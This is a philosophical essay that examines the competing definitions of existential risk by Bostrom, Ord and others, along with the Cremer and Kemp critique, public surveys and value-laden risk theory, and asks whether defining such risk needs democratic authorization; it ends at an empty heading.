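# Is defining existential risk a political act that needs democratic authorization?

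## The definitions of existential risk and who wrote them

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to humanity. Writers on the subject mostly focus on nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. The term in this sense dates from 2002, and a small research field, existential risk studies, has since developed around it. Wealthy donors fund the field, and some people in government read its work.

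People disagree about which futures are good, so they can also disagree about what humanity stands to lose. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) object that the usual definition builds in the moral outlook of a small, unrepresentative group, and they call the field's reliance on that outlook undemocratic. Assessing their objection requires looking at four definitions, which agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

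### The wordings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition depends on whether humanity could eventually recover, however many people die, so it excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade.

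Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four classes. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", roughly a form of life with capacities far beyond our own. A shriek is a posthuman future limited to a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and a whimper is a posthuman civilization that gradually loses the things we value. The last three classes make sense only to a reader who thinks humanity still has room to develop.

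In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition in an article called *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk now threatened "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" has a technical job. As Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only in the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the thing to avoid. "Desirable" does more, since it makes the definition depend on a judgment about which developments are worth having. The article also had a new list of four types, built around "technological maturity", which Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom as explaining by the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control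 over nature":

1. Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Humanity survives but never gets there, because civilization collapses for good, collapses again and again, or levels off.
3. Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair.
4. Humanity reaches maturity and then comes to ruin before it can realize its full potential.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord identify a problem with the 2013 wording. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so it seems odd to say that an existential catastrophe took place. Yet anyone who worries about such catastrophes would want to prevent the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose that a catastrophe is existential if it causes "the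 loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, and a later escape is a separate gain. They say little about value itself, which "refers simply to whatever it is we care about".

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the shortest definition, which is that existential risks are "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves regards this as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's 2013 definition, because extinction would also destroy that potential and because Ord uses "humanity" broadly enough to include our successors. Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia.

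Two related terms need less philosophy. Extinction risk is the risk that no humans survive, regardless of how good their future would have been. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend this term over "existential risk" wherever it is sufficient, arguing that everyone understands it. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide. Existential risks are the most severe risks of this kind, although writers who contrast the two terms reserve "global catastrophic risk" for disasters from which humanity could recover. Definitions often set a threshold for the share of the population killed, but there is no standard wording, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* warns that some of the definitions differ substantially.

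### A peaceful billion years

Cremer and Kemp describe a case that counts as an existential catastrophe under some of these definitions but not others. In it, humanity lives peacefully, sustainably and fairly for the next billion years and makes no major technological progress.

No global catastrophe in the ordinary sense has, since nobody has suffered mass harm. Nor has extinction, at least until the billion years are up. (The end of the period is a small puzzle for the word "premature". Greaves's picture of a full term is survival for as long as thermodynamics permits, and against that standard even an extinction a billion years from now comes early.)

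Bostrom's 2013 list most clearly classifies a civilization's leveling off below technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, of the second type, whatever its inhabitants think of their lives. The one-sentence definition alone doesn't require this conclusion, because it refers only to *desirable* development. A reader who sees nothing desirable in posthuman life could accept that definition word for word and still deny that leveling off would be an existential catastrophe.

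Bostrom's 2002 paper supports both answers too. It counts a permanent plateau as a crunch, so the answer should be yes. Earlier in the paper, though, Bostrom explains a terminal outcome as one that either annihilates people or cripples their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". If the people of the quiet future aspire to the life they have, their potential has not been crippled in that sense. Cremer and Kemp attribute the yes to "the original definition of existential risk", which they gloss as a failure to attain technological maturity. That gloss is fair for the 2013 types but loose for the 2002 sentence, which does not mention technology.

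It also matters whether these people cannot advance or do not want to. A society that could restart its research at any time, but in each generation prefers not to, arguably still has its potential. According to Greaves, Ord considers a reading that equates potential with the value of the best future still possible. On that reading, the society loses no potential until it can no longer restart its research. Greaves rejects this reading because the best future would still be possible under a world dictatorship with a one per cent chance of escape, so humanity's potential would have to count as intact, which hardly anyone who uses the concept would want to say.

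Under Ord's three categories, the quiet world is probably not an existential catastrophe. It still has people and has kept its civilization, and it is hard to describe as "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A reader can still count the quiet world as an existential catastrophe under his definition by holding that the lost futures were so much better that losing them amounts to losing nearly everything.

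Under the expected-value definition, the answer depends on numbers that each evaluator must supply. Suppose the world irrevocably decides at some date to stop developing technology. Before that date, two futures were possible, a technological one and a quiet one. Following Greaves, one can measure a future's worth by what would be lost if humanity ended painlessly today. The figures below are invented for illustration.

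| Evaluator | Worth of technological future | Worth of quiet future | Chance of technological future before the decision | Expected value before | Expected value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 50% | 50.5 | 1 | 98% |
| B | 100 | 80 | 50% | 90 | 80 | 11% |
| C | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1.99 | 1 | just under 50% |

Greaves suggests 90% as the threshold for "a large fraction" and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. For A, the decision is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. B values the quiet life fairly highly, so for B it is a modest loss. C has the same values as A but already thought the technological future unlikely, so for C the loss falls just short of even the 50% threshold. Someone who ranked the quiet future above the technological one would count the decision as a gain.

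If humanity drifts through its billion years without making that decision, there may be no event to call a catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition requires one. They count this in its favour because people think more naturally about events than about non-events, whereas under Bostrom's wording a failure to reach the best available future is itself a catastrophe.

So the charge that the field treats a contented plateau as a disaster on a par with nuclear extinction is accurate for some of these texts and needs extra premises for others. Calling the two "on a par" also needs an extra premise, because outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. Sharing a category comes closer to implying equal badness on Greaves's approach, which takes premature extinction as the benchmark and counts only events that are about as bad or worse.

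### The authors and their institutions

Three people wrote the four definitions. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the first paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study existential risk, according to the entry *existential risk* on LessWrong, an online forum close to the field. The institute published Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition as a technical report in 2015, and both listed it as their affiliation. Cotton-Barratt also listed the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization of the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, credits him with a pivotal role in that movement and lists the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the UK Prime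 Minister's Office among the bodies he has advised. Greaves's survey of the competing definitions, the most careful one, also comes from Oxford, where it was a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute.

According to Cremer and Kemp, most of the wider field was also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They trace the best-known definitions and the most widely read books to a single outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. They use the term for a combination of transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond present human biology), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that the effects of our choices on the far future can outweigh their effects now). They add that not every author in the tradition holds all three views.

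Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, but the definitions remained in use because other people had already adopted them. A critic who wants the wording changed now has no institute to petition and would have to persuade the people who use it one by one.

### Reporting, stipulating, proposing

The purpose of a definition determines what critics can fairly demand of it. Some definitions report how people already use a word. For example, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found that writers more often use "existential risk" for scenarios in which the species dies out. It cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose website at the time explained the term that way. Anyone can check whether such a report is true by reading what people write, and a person needs no more permission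 to make one than a lexicographer does.

Other definitions stipulate what a term means within one text. In 2002 Bostrom wrote "I shall use the following definition", which strictly bound only him. Although a stipulation cannot be false, it can mislead if the chosen word already suggests something else, as "existential" suggests that existence is at stake. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint but keeps the word for continuity with earlier discussion.

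A definition can also be a proposal that other people change how they talk. Philosophers use the term "conceptual engineering" for assessing concepts and deliberately changing them, rather than only describing them as a lexicographer would. Cotton-Barratt and Ord did this openly when they suggested a new definition and advised readers when to say "extinction risk" instead. They also coined "existential hope" for the chance of something extremely good, and hoped the label would help others to "make better judgements about what courses to pursue". Judging such a proposal means asking whether it is useful, to whom, and for what.

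These boundaries are not firm. Bostrom wrote his 2002 definition as a stipulation for one paper, and Greaves estimates that Bostrom's later version is now probably the most cited definition in the literature. This change happened as more people adopted the concept, and no single author decided on it, so it is hard to say when, if ever, someone should have sought democratic authorization.

### Three meanings of "political"

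Calling a definition of existential risk political may mean that it expresses values. It is hard to deny that the four definitions do. One contains the word "desirable", another leaves a blank for whatever we care about, and "potential", on any of the more plausible readings, means potential for something good. Bostrom concedes that counting extinction as a disaster rests on an implicit assumption that it is not worse to be alive than not.

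A second claim is that the definition gives some people power over others, because it changes what researchers study, what donors fund or what officials write into law. This is a claim about cause and effect, so a close reading of the definition cannot establish it. It could also be true of a definition with hardly any moral content, such as a technical threshold that decides which projects qualify for a grant.

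The third claim is that the authors needed democratic authorization, meaning that people must first give them permission, through a fair procedure, to decide on their behalf. This doesn't follow from either of the other claims. A diarist can write definitions full of moral judgment and affect nobody. A novelist may change how a whole generation thinks about marriage, which is a kind of power, but few would say she needed the public's permission first. Anyone who argues that the authors needed permission because their wording contains values must therefore add two premises, one about what the definition has done to other people and one about which kinds of influence require their consent.

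## The objection that a few researchers have spoken for humanity

Cremer and Kemp posted the first version of *Democratising Risk* in December 2021 and republished an updated text as a book chapter in 2024. They were criticizing their own colleagues, as Cremer listed the Future of Humanity Institute among her affiliations and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They object that the field studies the fate of everyone while relying on the values of a few people. In the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper, they say they agree with some facets of transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism, so their objection doesn't depend on those views being false.

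### From three beliefs to a complaint about elites

Cremer and Kemp begin with three beliefs that they find in the field's founding papers and, to varying degrees, in its best-known books:

1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, particularly because posthuman beings could live more fulfilling lives than ours.
2. It would be an existential catastrophe if humanity failed to realize this value or lost the capacity to do so.
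3. We have an overwhelming moral obligation to prevent that failure, including by exceptional actions.

The size of the loss from extinction depends heavily on the moral theory used to measure it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10^16 future human lives. If every life counts equally, whether or not the person exists yet, the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive would make up less than a millionth of the loss. Someone who thinks that failing to create happy people harms nobody would exclude nearly all of that loss, but could still regard extinction as terrible because 8 billion people would die.

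Cremer and Kemp then argue that few people hold these beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarianism is only one of these theories, so its share must be smaller. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 members who responded were male and the median age was between 30 and 33.

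This is weak evidence about humanity. Cremer and Kemp say that philosophers have reached no consensus on moral theory, so a definition built on a rival theory might be just as unrepresentative. The later survey in Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, so it doesn't represent the public either. The 2007 figures on transhumanists cover only people who joined an association. Many people who would never join one might welcome a much longer life or a sharper memory, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. They infer that the combination of all three views is "likely a rare view among the global population". That is plausible, since a combination can't be more common than its least common part, but they haven't measured it.

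One commenter on the Cremer and Kemp forum post made a similar but broader complaint, that the paper often asserts its case with a citation or two instead of arguing for it. Another replied that Cremer and Kemp don't have to refute the dominant outlook to show that a lack of variety does harm.

Cremer and Kemp grant that a view's popularity is not evidence of whether it is true, but they think it matters that the field's outlook is unusual. One of their concerns is democratic. They borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making powers and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They think the field fits this definition, and they reject the defence that its members are only scholars, because those scholars seek influence over policy. Their other concern is that it is risky to let one small group's moral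 theory guide decisions about the whole species, since every moral theory has some implications that strike us as wrong and experts disagree about which theory is correct.

They add that researchers could consult the people concerned. Bostrom's wording covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes beings that may never exist, but a researcher who studies the survival of *Homo sapiens* can ask living people what future they want.

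### What members of the public say

Psychologists have started to ask the public about these questions. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% considered human extinction bad. They also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which is close to a direct test of support for total utilitarianism. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the neutral midpoint.

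Their main experiments adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. People who mainly count deaths should choose the first difference, while people who think extinction is uniquely bad because it also ends humanity's future should choose the second.

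Other participants answered the same questions about a changed scenario. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile without killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider long-term consequences, and in a fourth they read that a surviving humanity would enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The table gives the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

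| Sample | Basic version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 95% |

The gap in the basic version, between about a fifth of the public and 86% of the committed group, is better evidence for Cremer and Kemp's argument than either of the surveys they rely on. But the researchers recruited the committed group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and the 86% figure is based on only 28 of its members.

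A defender of the field can point to the right-hand side of the table. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people often overlook the long-term consequences of extinction and might agree more with the philosophers after reflection. They also found that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), the Future of Life Institute's account of the experiments, concludes that lay views "may be relatively unstable".

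But with the reminder alone, the American share was only 39%. The large majorities appeared only when the researchers told participants that the future would be wonderful, with no wars, crime or sadness. Almost anyone would accept that description, which did not mention posthumans or computer simulations of people. Participants could therefore agree that losing such a future would be uniquely bad without agreeing with Bostrom about what a good future contains.

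*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys of online samples in the United States and China, conducted between 2022 and 2024. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, as did 70% of a Chinese sample. Across the three samples, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% said it would be good.

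In the same surveys, the answers depended heavily on the wording. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. The researchers also trained some participants for 10 to 15 minutes in expected-value reasoning, the method behind much of the field's case for its own importance, but their priorities barely changed.

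Most people in these samples agree with the field that extinction would be bad, but far fewer give it the special weight that the field's leading thinkers do. Neither article reports a question about a humanity that survives but stops developing, so both sides are still guessing whether most people would call that a catastrophe, as Bostrom does in his 2013 list.

### Leaving potential open until later

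Ord replies to the charge that the definition imposes one group's values. As Cremer and Kemp summarize him, humanity's potential is the entire set of futures open to it, and nobody has to choose among them yet. Humanity should first reduce existential risk to a minimum, which he calls existential security, and only then begin the Long Reflection, a patient collective discussion of what its potential is.

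Cremer and Kemp answer that we must know what our potential is before we can know which events threaten it. Without that knowledge, we could not tell when we had reached existential security and could start reflecting on our potential. They also doubt that Ord stays neutral in practice, since his book dwells admiringly on expansion into space. They see an advantage in Bostrom's explicit commitment to technological maturity, because readers can more easily reject values that an author states openly.

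Stated that strongly, the answer would also rule out reasonable precautions. Suppose trustees look after a farm for heirs who haven't decided what to do with it. The trustees can insure the farm against fire without knowing the heirs' plans, because a fire would ruin nearly any plan. Extinction is like the fire in this respect. Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would want to avoid extinction, and that an asteroid strike could eliminate many plausibly good options.

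The trustees face a conflict if they have to sell a field to pay for the insurance, because some of the heirs' plans need the field. Many choices about existential risk involve similar conflicts. Transhumanists see a threat in slowing technology down, while other people see one in speeding it up. Someone has to decide which futures to put at risk to protect others, and that decision can't wait for the Long Reflection.

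Dystopias raise a similar difficulty, because identifying one means judging how much of value is left. Ord, as quoted in the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of our potential and leaves hardly any, and he keeps the exact thresholds vague. A reader can apply that test to extinction without a theory of the good life, but applying it to a stable, comfortable society under permanent surveillance requires a view about how much freedom matters.

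People also disagree about where the agreed cases end. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe but never explains why people who prize virtue, freedom or equality should agree. On the Cremer and Kemp forum post, a commenter objected that a future without industry would bring back a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6%. Another replied that such a life is tenable under some moral codes but not others, and that this was the point. But people with different moral codes can still agree that so many child deaths would be terrible. Nearly everyone may well want to avoid an unrecoverable collapse, as they do extinction, though no survey cited in this dispute has tested this.

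Outcomes that people agree are bad therefore give Ord a starting list of threats, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody can identify any threat to humanity's potential before specifying what that potential is. But this agreement doesn't settle how much to sacrifice to avert those threats. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because future people would never exist. She and Bostrom could both oppose nuclear war and still disagree about whether a slightly lower chance of extinction is worth a large sacrifice by people alive today.

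### Genocide and the loss of a people

Cremer and Kemp think the usual definition is too broad, while Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in their book *Calamity Theory*, object to what it leaves out. In the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, they start from Bostrom's 2002 table of risks, which classifies genocide as terminal but local, and therefore not existential. They quote his remark that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

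Schuster and Woods argue that genocide meets Bostrom's own standard for existential risk because its perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the earth, which limits what humanity can become. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now fear from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

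Bostrom had complained that a database of research papers held far more work on dung beetles than on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. In their view, scholars had studied the destruction of human groups at length, but Bostrom's criteria hid that work.

Bostrom uses the category to set priorities in his 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, so putting genocide in another category makes preventing it a lower priority. A defender can still answer that this doesn't make genocide less evil. The claim that genocide literally fits the definition is harder to support. The loss of a people is permanent, but whether it drastically reduces humanity's potential depends on how much of that potential lies in the variety of its peoples. Bostrom's classification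 implies one answer, and he gives no argument for it.

This criticism also shows a limit of the remedy Cremer and Kemp favour, which is to study only extinction risk. Researchers would avoid disputes about technological maturity, but genocide would fall even more clearly outside their subject.

### What Cremer and Kemp want changed

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate four kinds of work that they think the current definitions combine. Two of these, studying the possible causes of global catastrophe and of human extinction, are largely empirical. The other two are ethical. Extinction ethics concerns how good or bad human extinction would be, and existential ethics concerns how good or bad different forms of society would be. A scientist could then estimate the chance that a pathogen kills everyone without first deciding whether a world without space travel would be bad.

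They also ask scholars to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, adopt newer methods of risk assessment from climate science and disaster research, and bring people with different values and backgrounds into the field.

Their demand for democracy mostly concerns policy. The abstract of the 2021 version refers to "democratising its policy recommendations". The 2024 text says that recommendations should go through deliberative assemblies and "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens", since those citizens will bear the risks. It also suggests surveys, and assemblies in which people from around the world could discuss the futures they prefer.

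Requiring approval of recommendations is a substantial demand, but it is less than requiring a vote on the definition. Cremer and Kemp do not say that Bostrom needed permission to write his definition in 2002, or that scholars should submit new definitions to the public. They encourage other scholars to revise or abandon the old approach, which is how academics ordinarily deal with a concept they dislike. The assemblies on preferred futures come closest to democratic control of the definition, because their conclusions could inform what "potential" means.

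A commenter on the Cremer and Kemp forum post pointed out that the paper doesn't discuss how to include future generations in a democratic process. This gap is serious because, if humanity includes everyone yet to be born, an assembly of living citizens would, like a few philosophers, speak for people who never chose it. But the assembly would still represent the living far better than the philosophers do, and they have no mandate from the unborn either.

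### A stronger argument in four premises

The title of the paper, and the charge that the field is undemocratic, can suggest a more radical thesis than the one Cremer and Kemp defend. Written out, it would run as follows:

1. The definition of existential risk rests on contested values.
2. The definition gives its authors power over other people.
3. Power of this kind needs democratic authorization.
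4. Nobody gave the authors that authorization.

Therefore, the authors have exercised power that they had no right to exercise.

Cremer and Kemp plainly defend premise 1. They also give evidence for something close to premise 2 by describing the influence that scholars in the field have on policy, although influence from giving advice is not the same as power from a definition. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, also report that the field has attracted a lot of private funding and that the concept is entering mainstream political discourse.

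Cremer and Kemp's claims match the remaining premises less closely. They say that choosing which risks to take "must be a democratic endeavour", which is a principle about collective decisions rather than definitions. Much of their support for it is practical, since they expect democratic procedures to make fewer mistakes and to restrain harmful measures. Someone can accept those reasons and still deny that Bostrom and Ord wronged anybody by writing without a mandate. On premise 4, Cremer and Kemp describe the field as unrepresentative, which is a different failing from being unauthorized, since voters can authorize a very unrepresentative parliament.

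Schuster and Woods support premise 1 on different grounds, and they fault Bostrom for sidelining public consultation. But they don't argue in *Endgame Philosophy* that a philosopher needs prior consent to define a term. So neither pair of critics defends all four premises, and the full argument is a reconstruction of what would be needed to show that the definition itself was illegitimate. In place of the third premise, Cremer and Kemp need only the weaker one that the people who will bear a policy's risks should have a say before anyone adopts it. Accepting that premise doesn't require changing any definition of existential risk.

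## Whether a definition of risk can be free of values

The first premise of that argument is that the definition of existential risk rests on contested values. Researchers who study ordinary hazards, such as power stations and industrial chemicals, have argued since the 1980s that every definition of risk does. If they are right, the premise is true, but critics cannot hold it against Bostrom or Ord in particular.

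In *Defining Risk* (1984), Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope called the creation of a definition of risk "a political act". They meant that whoever writes a definition expresses their own values about how much different kinds of harm matter for a particular decision. The appropriate definition may change with the decision, the technology or the person deciding. *Readings in Risk* (2013), an anthology that includes the article, summarizes its thesis as saying that risk has no single definition. The article illustrates this with six competing energy technologies, whose relative riskiness depended on the definition used.

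### The choices inside a definition

In *Risk*, a later guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff describes the choices that go into a definition, such as how broadly to define the hazard. A regulator can treat all uses of asbestos as one problem, or treat brake linings and insulation separately. Grouping can turn several minor hazards into a major one. The National Academies give a similar example from chemistry, in which an analyst can assess a narrow class of compounds such as dioxins, or assess thousands of organochlorines together and treat chlorine as the risk.

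Defining risk also requires choosing which harms to count, such as death, illness, or damage to plants and animals. Fischhoff points out that a definition based on only one kind of harm favours technologies that cause many kinds, because it leaves out most of their damage.

Even people who agree to count only deaths have to choose a unit. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous in accidental deaths per employee. The two measures diverged because each miner was producing more coal. Fischhoff takes the example from Crouch and Wilson, who suggest that a government that needs a certain amount of coal should look at deaths per ton, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per worker. Measuring lost life expectancy gives extra weight to the deaths of young people, who have more years to lose, but counting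 all deaths equally is also a value judgment.

The analyst then has to decide which of a technology's effects to count, such as deaths that occur decades later or accidents in the mines that supply a power station's fuel. Fischhoff adds that a hazard can do harm even if the feared accident never happens, since worry takes up people's time and energy and can hasten the end of a marriage. An analyst who includes worry must decide whether to count the worry people actually feel or only what they would feel if they knew the best available evidence.

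Readers can no longer see most of these choices once an analyst combines everything into one number. The National Academies describe three alternatives. Analysts can report a separate estimate for each harmful effect, give extra weight to qualitative features of a risk, or use explicit measures of people's values and attitudes to risk. The National Academies cite the 1984 article as an example of the second approach. Weights let readers see the priorities, but analysts cannot determine how many injuries are as bad as one death by measuring a power station.

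### Slovic on definition as power

The psychologist Paul Slovic goes further in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999). He argues that defining risk is "an exercise in power" because a different definition can rank a different option first, so whoever controls the definition controls the rational solution to the problem.

*The Risk Game*, an earlier manuscript by Slovic (1997), gives the reasoning at greater length. Slovic compares risk to a game. Games can have opponents, time limits or winners, but no single feature belongs to all of them. Similarly, a risk can involve probability, dread, unfairness or lack of consent, and the people concerned have to decide which of these matter for the problem at hand. Slovic rejects the traditional view, on which a risk consists of the probability and consequences of a bad event and its other features are incidental, as colour is to an eye.

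By this standard, all four definitions of existential risk are traditional. They depend on how much humanity would lose and, in most versions, whether it could recover, but they leave out who causes the danger and whether anyone agreed to it. Under these definitions, an asteroid and a privately run laboratory that each have a one in a million chance of killing everyone pose the same existential risk, although many people would object far more to the laboratory. Leaving out responsibility and consent is a choice about what matters, and it would be one even if Bostrom had never mentioned technology.

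Slovic's evidence supports his claim about values better than his claim about power. In the coal example, the government and the labour leader can each use the measure they prefer, and neither controls the other. A definition gives someone control only when others adopt it or have to use it, for instance because a law requires it. Slovic also writes that "real risk" does not exist, since every estimate depends on models and judgment. One can reject that claim and still accept the rest of his argument. The chance that an asteroid hits the earth next year doesn't depend on anyone's culture, but the decision to rank asteroids by expected deaths depends on what people care about.

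### Three invented hazards

A comparison of threats to humanity shows the same dependence. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that eight billion people face three hazards over the same period:

- Hazard A has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of them, after which humanity recovers fully.
- Hazard B has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone.
- Hazard C has a 2% chance of ending technological progress for ever, and it kills nobody.

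| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 16 million | 8 million | 0 | A |
| Chance of extinction | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | B |
| Chance of losing humanity's potential, if a permanent plateau counts as total loss | 0 | 0.1% | 2% | C |

Expected deaths are the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance that they do. On this measure, a 0.1% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 8 million people. Fischhoff points out that averages ignore how harm is spread over time, so a technology that kills a few people every year looks the same as one that is usually harmless but very rarely catastrophic. Someone who thinks extinction is also bad because it ends humanity's future will want to add to B's total. If the lost future counts for as much as another 8 billion deaths, B's total rises to 16 million, the same as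 A's, and if it counts for more, B is worse.

Hazard C is twenty times as likely as B, so its expected loss is larger for anyone who thinks a permanent plateau would deprive humanity of more than a twentieth of its potential. A person could believe this and still regard the plateau as a fairly good outcome.

Setting a threshold for existential loss changes the result again. Suppose someone thinks the plateau would deprive humanity of 10% of its potential. The expected loss from C is then 0.2%, twice the loss from B. But if only losses above 50% count as existential, which is the lower of the two thresholds Greaves considers reasonable, C poses no existential risk, despite its larger expected loss.

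The three measures don't contradict one another, since they measure different things, and a reader learns more from the whole table than from one row. The disagreement starts when people ask which hazard is the greatest risk, or which to deal with first, because they then have to pick a row or combine the rows.

### Whether scientists can leave the values to others

A defender of neutral science might accept all this and still want to keep values out of the research itself. Fischhoff's *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015) distinguishes the ethical judgments people make in setting the terms of an analysis from the scientific judgments they make in conducting it. Choosing a row of the table is an ethical judgment in this sense, while estimating the 2% and the 0.1% is a scientific one. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether ethical judgments also enter into estimates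 like these.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that making value judgments is part of a scientist's job because accepting hypotheses is. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example is that we should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

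The same trade-off appears in tests for carcinogens. Fischhoff notes that researchers who study many chemicals with small samples raise fewer false alarms but miss more real carcinogens. Their design favors the interests of a chemical's makers over those of the people exposed to it, even if nobody intended this.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to decisions scientists make well before they accept a conclusion. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Wrongly calling borderline cases cancerous may lead to needless regulation, while wrongly calling them benign may lead to people getting cancer. Douglas argues that scientists should weigh these consequences when deciding how to handle uncertain cases.

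Richard Jeffrey had already answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey may need different levels of confidence that a vaccine is safe. No single decision to accept the hypothesis would suit both of them, but they could both use the same probability. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%.

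Gregor Betz offers a way round that objection in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He argues that scientists can make their uncertainty explicit and weaken a claim until it is as secure as the facts we rely on every day. They might give a wide range for the chance of a disaster instead of a single figure such as 2%, or say only that current knowledge doesn't rule it out. No reasonable difference in values would then lead anyone to reject the claim.

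Betz's defence succeeds in principle, but it can make estimates much less informative. Human extinction has never happened, so estimates of its probability rely heavily on theory and personal judgment. A range that no reasonable person could dispute might run from almost nothing to several per cent, and a government could do little with it. Scientists who narrow the range to make it more useful face Rudner's question again.

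But even if Jeffrey and Betz are completely right, their arguments don't make the definition of existential risk free of values. A probability is always the probability of something. A scientist can give a very cautious estimate, such as a 0.01% to 10% chance of losing humanity's long-term potential, without saying what that potential is.

### Mixed claims

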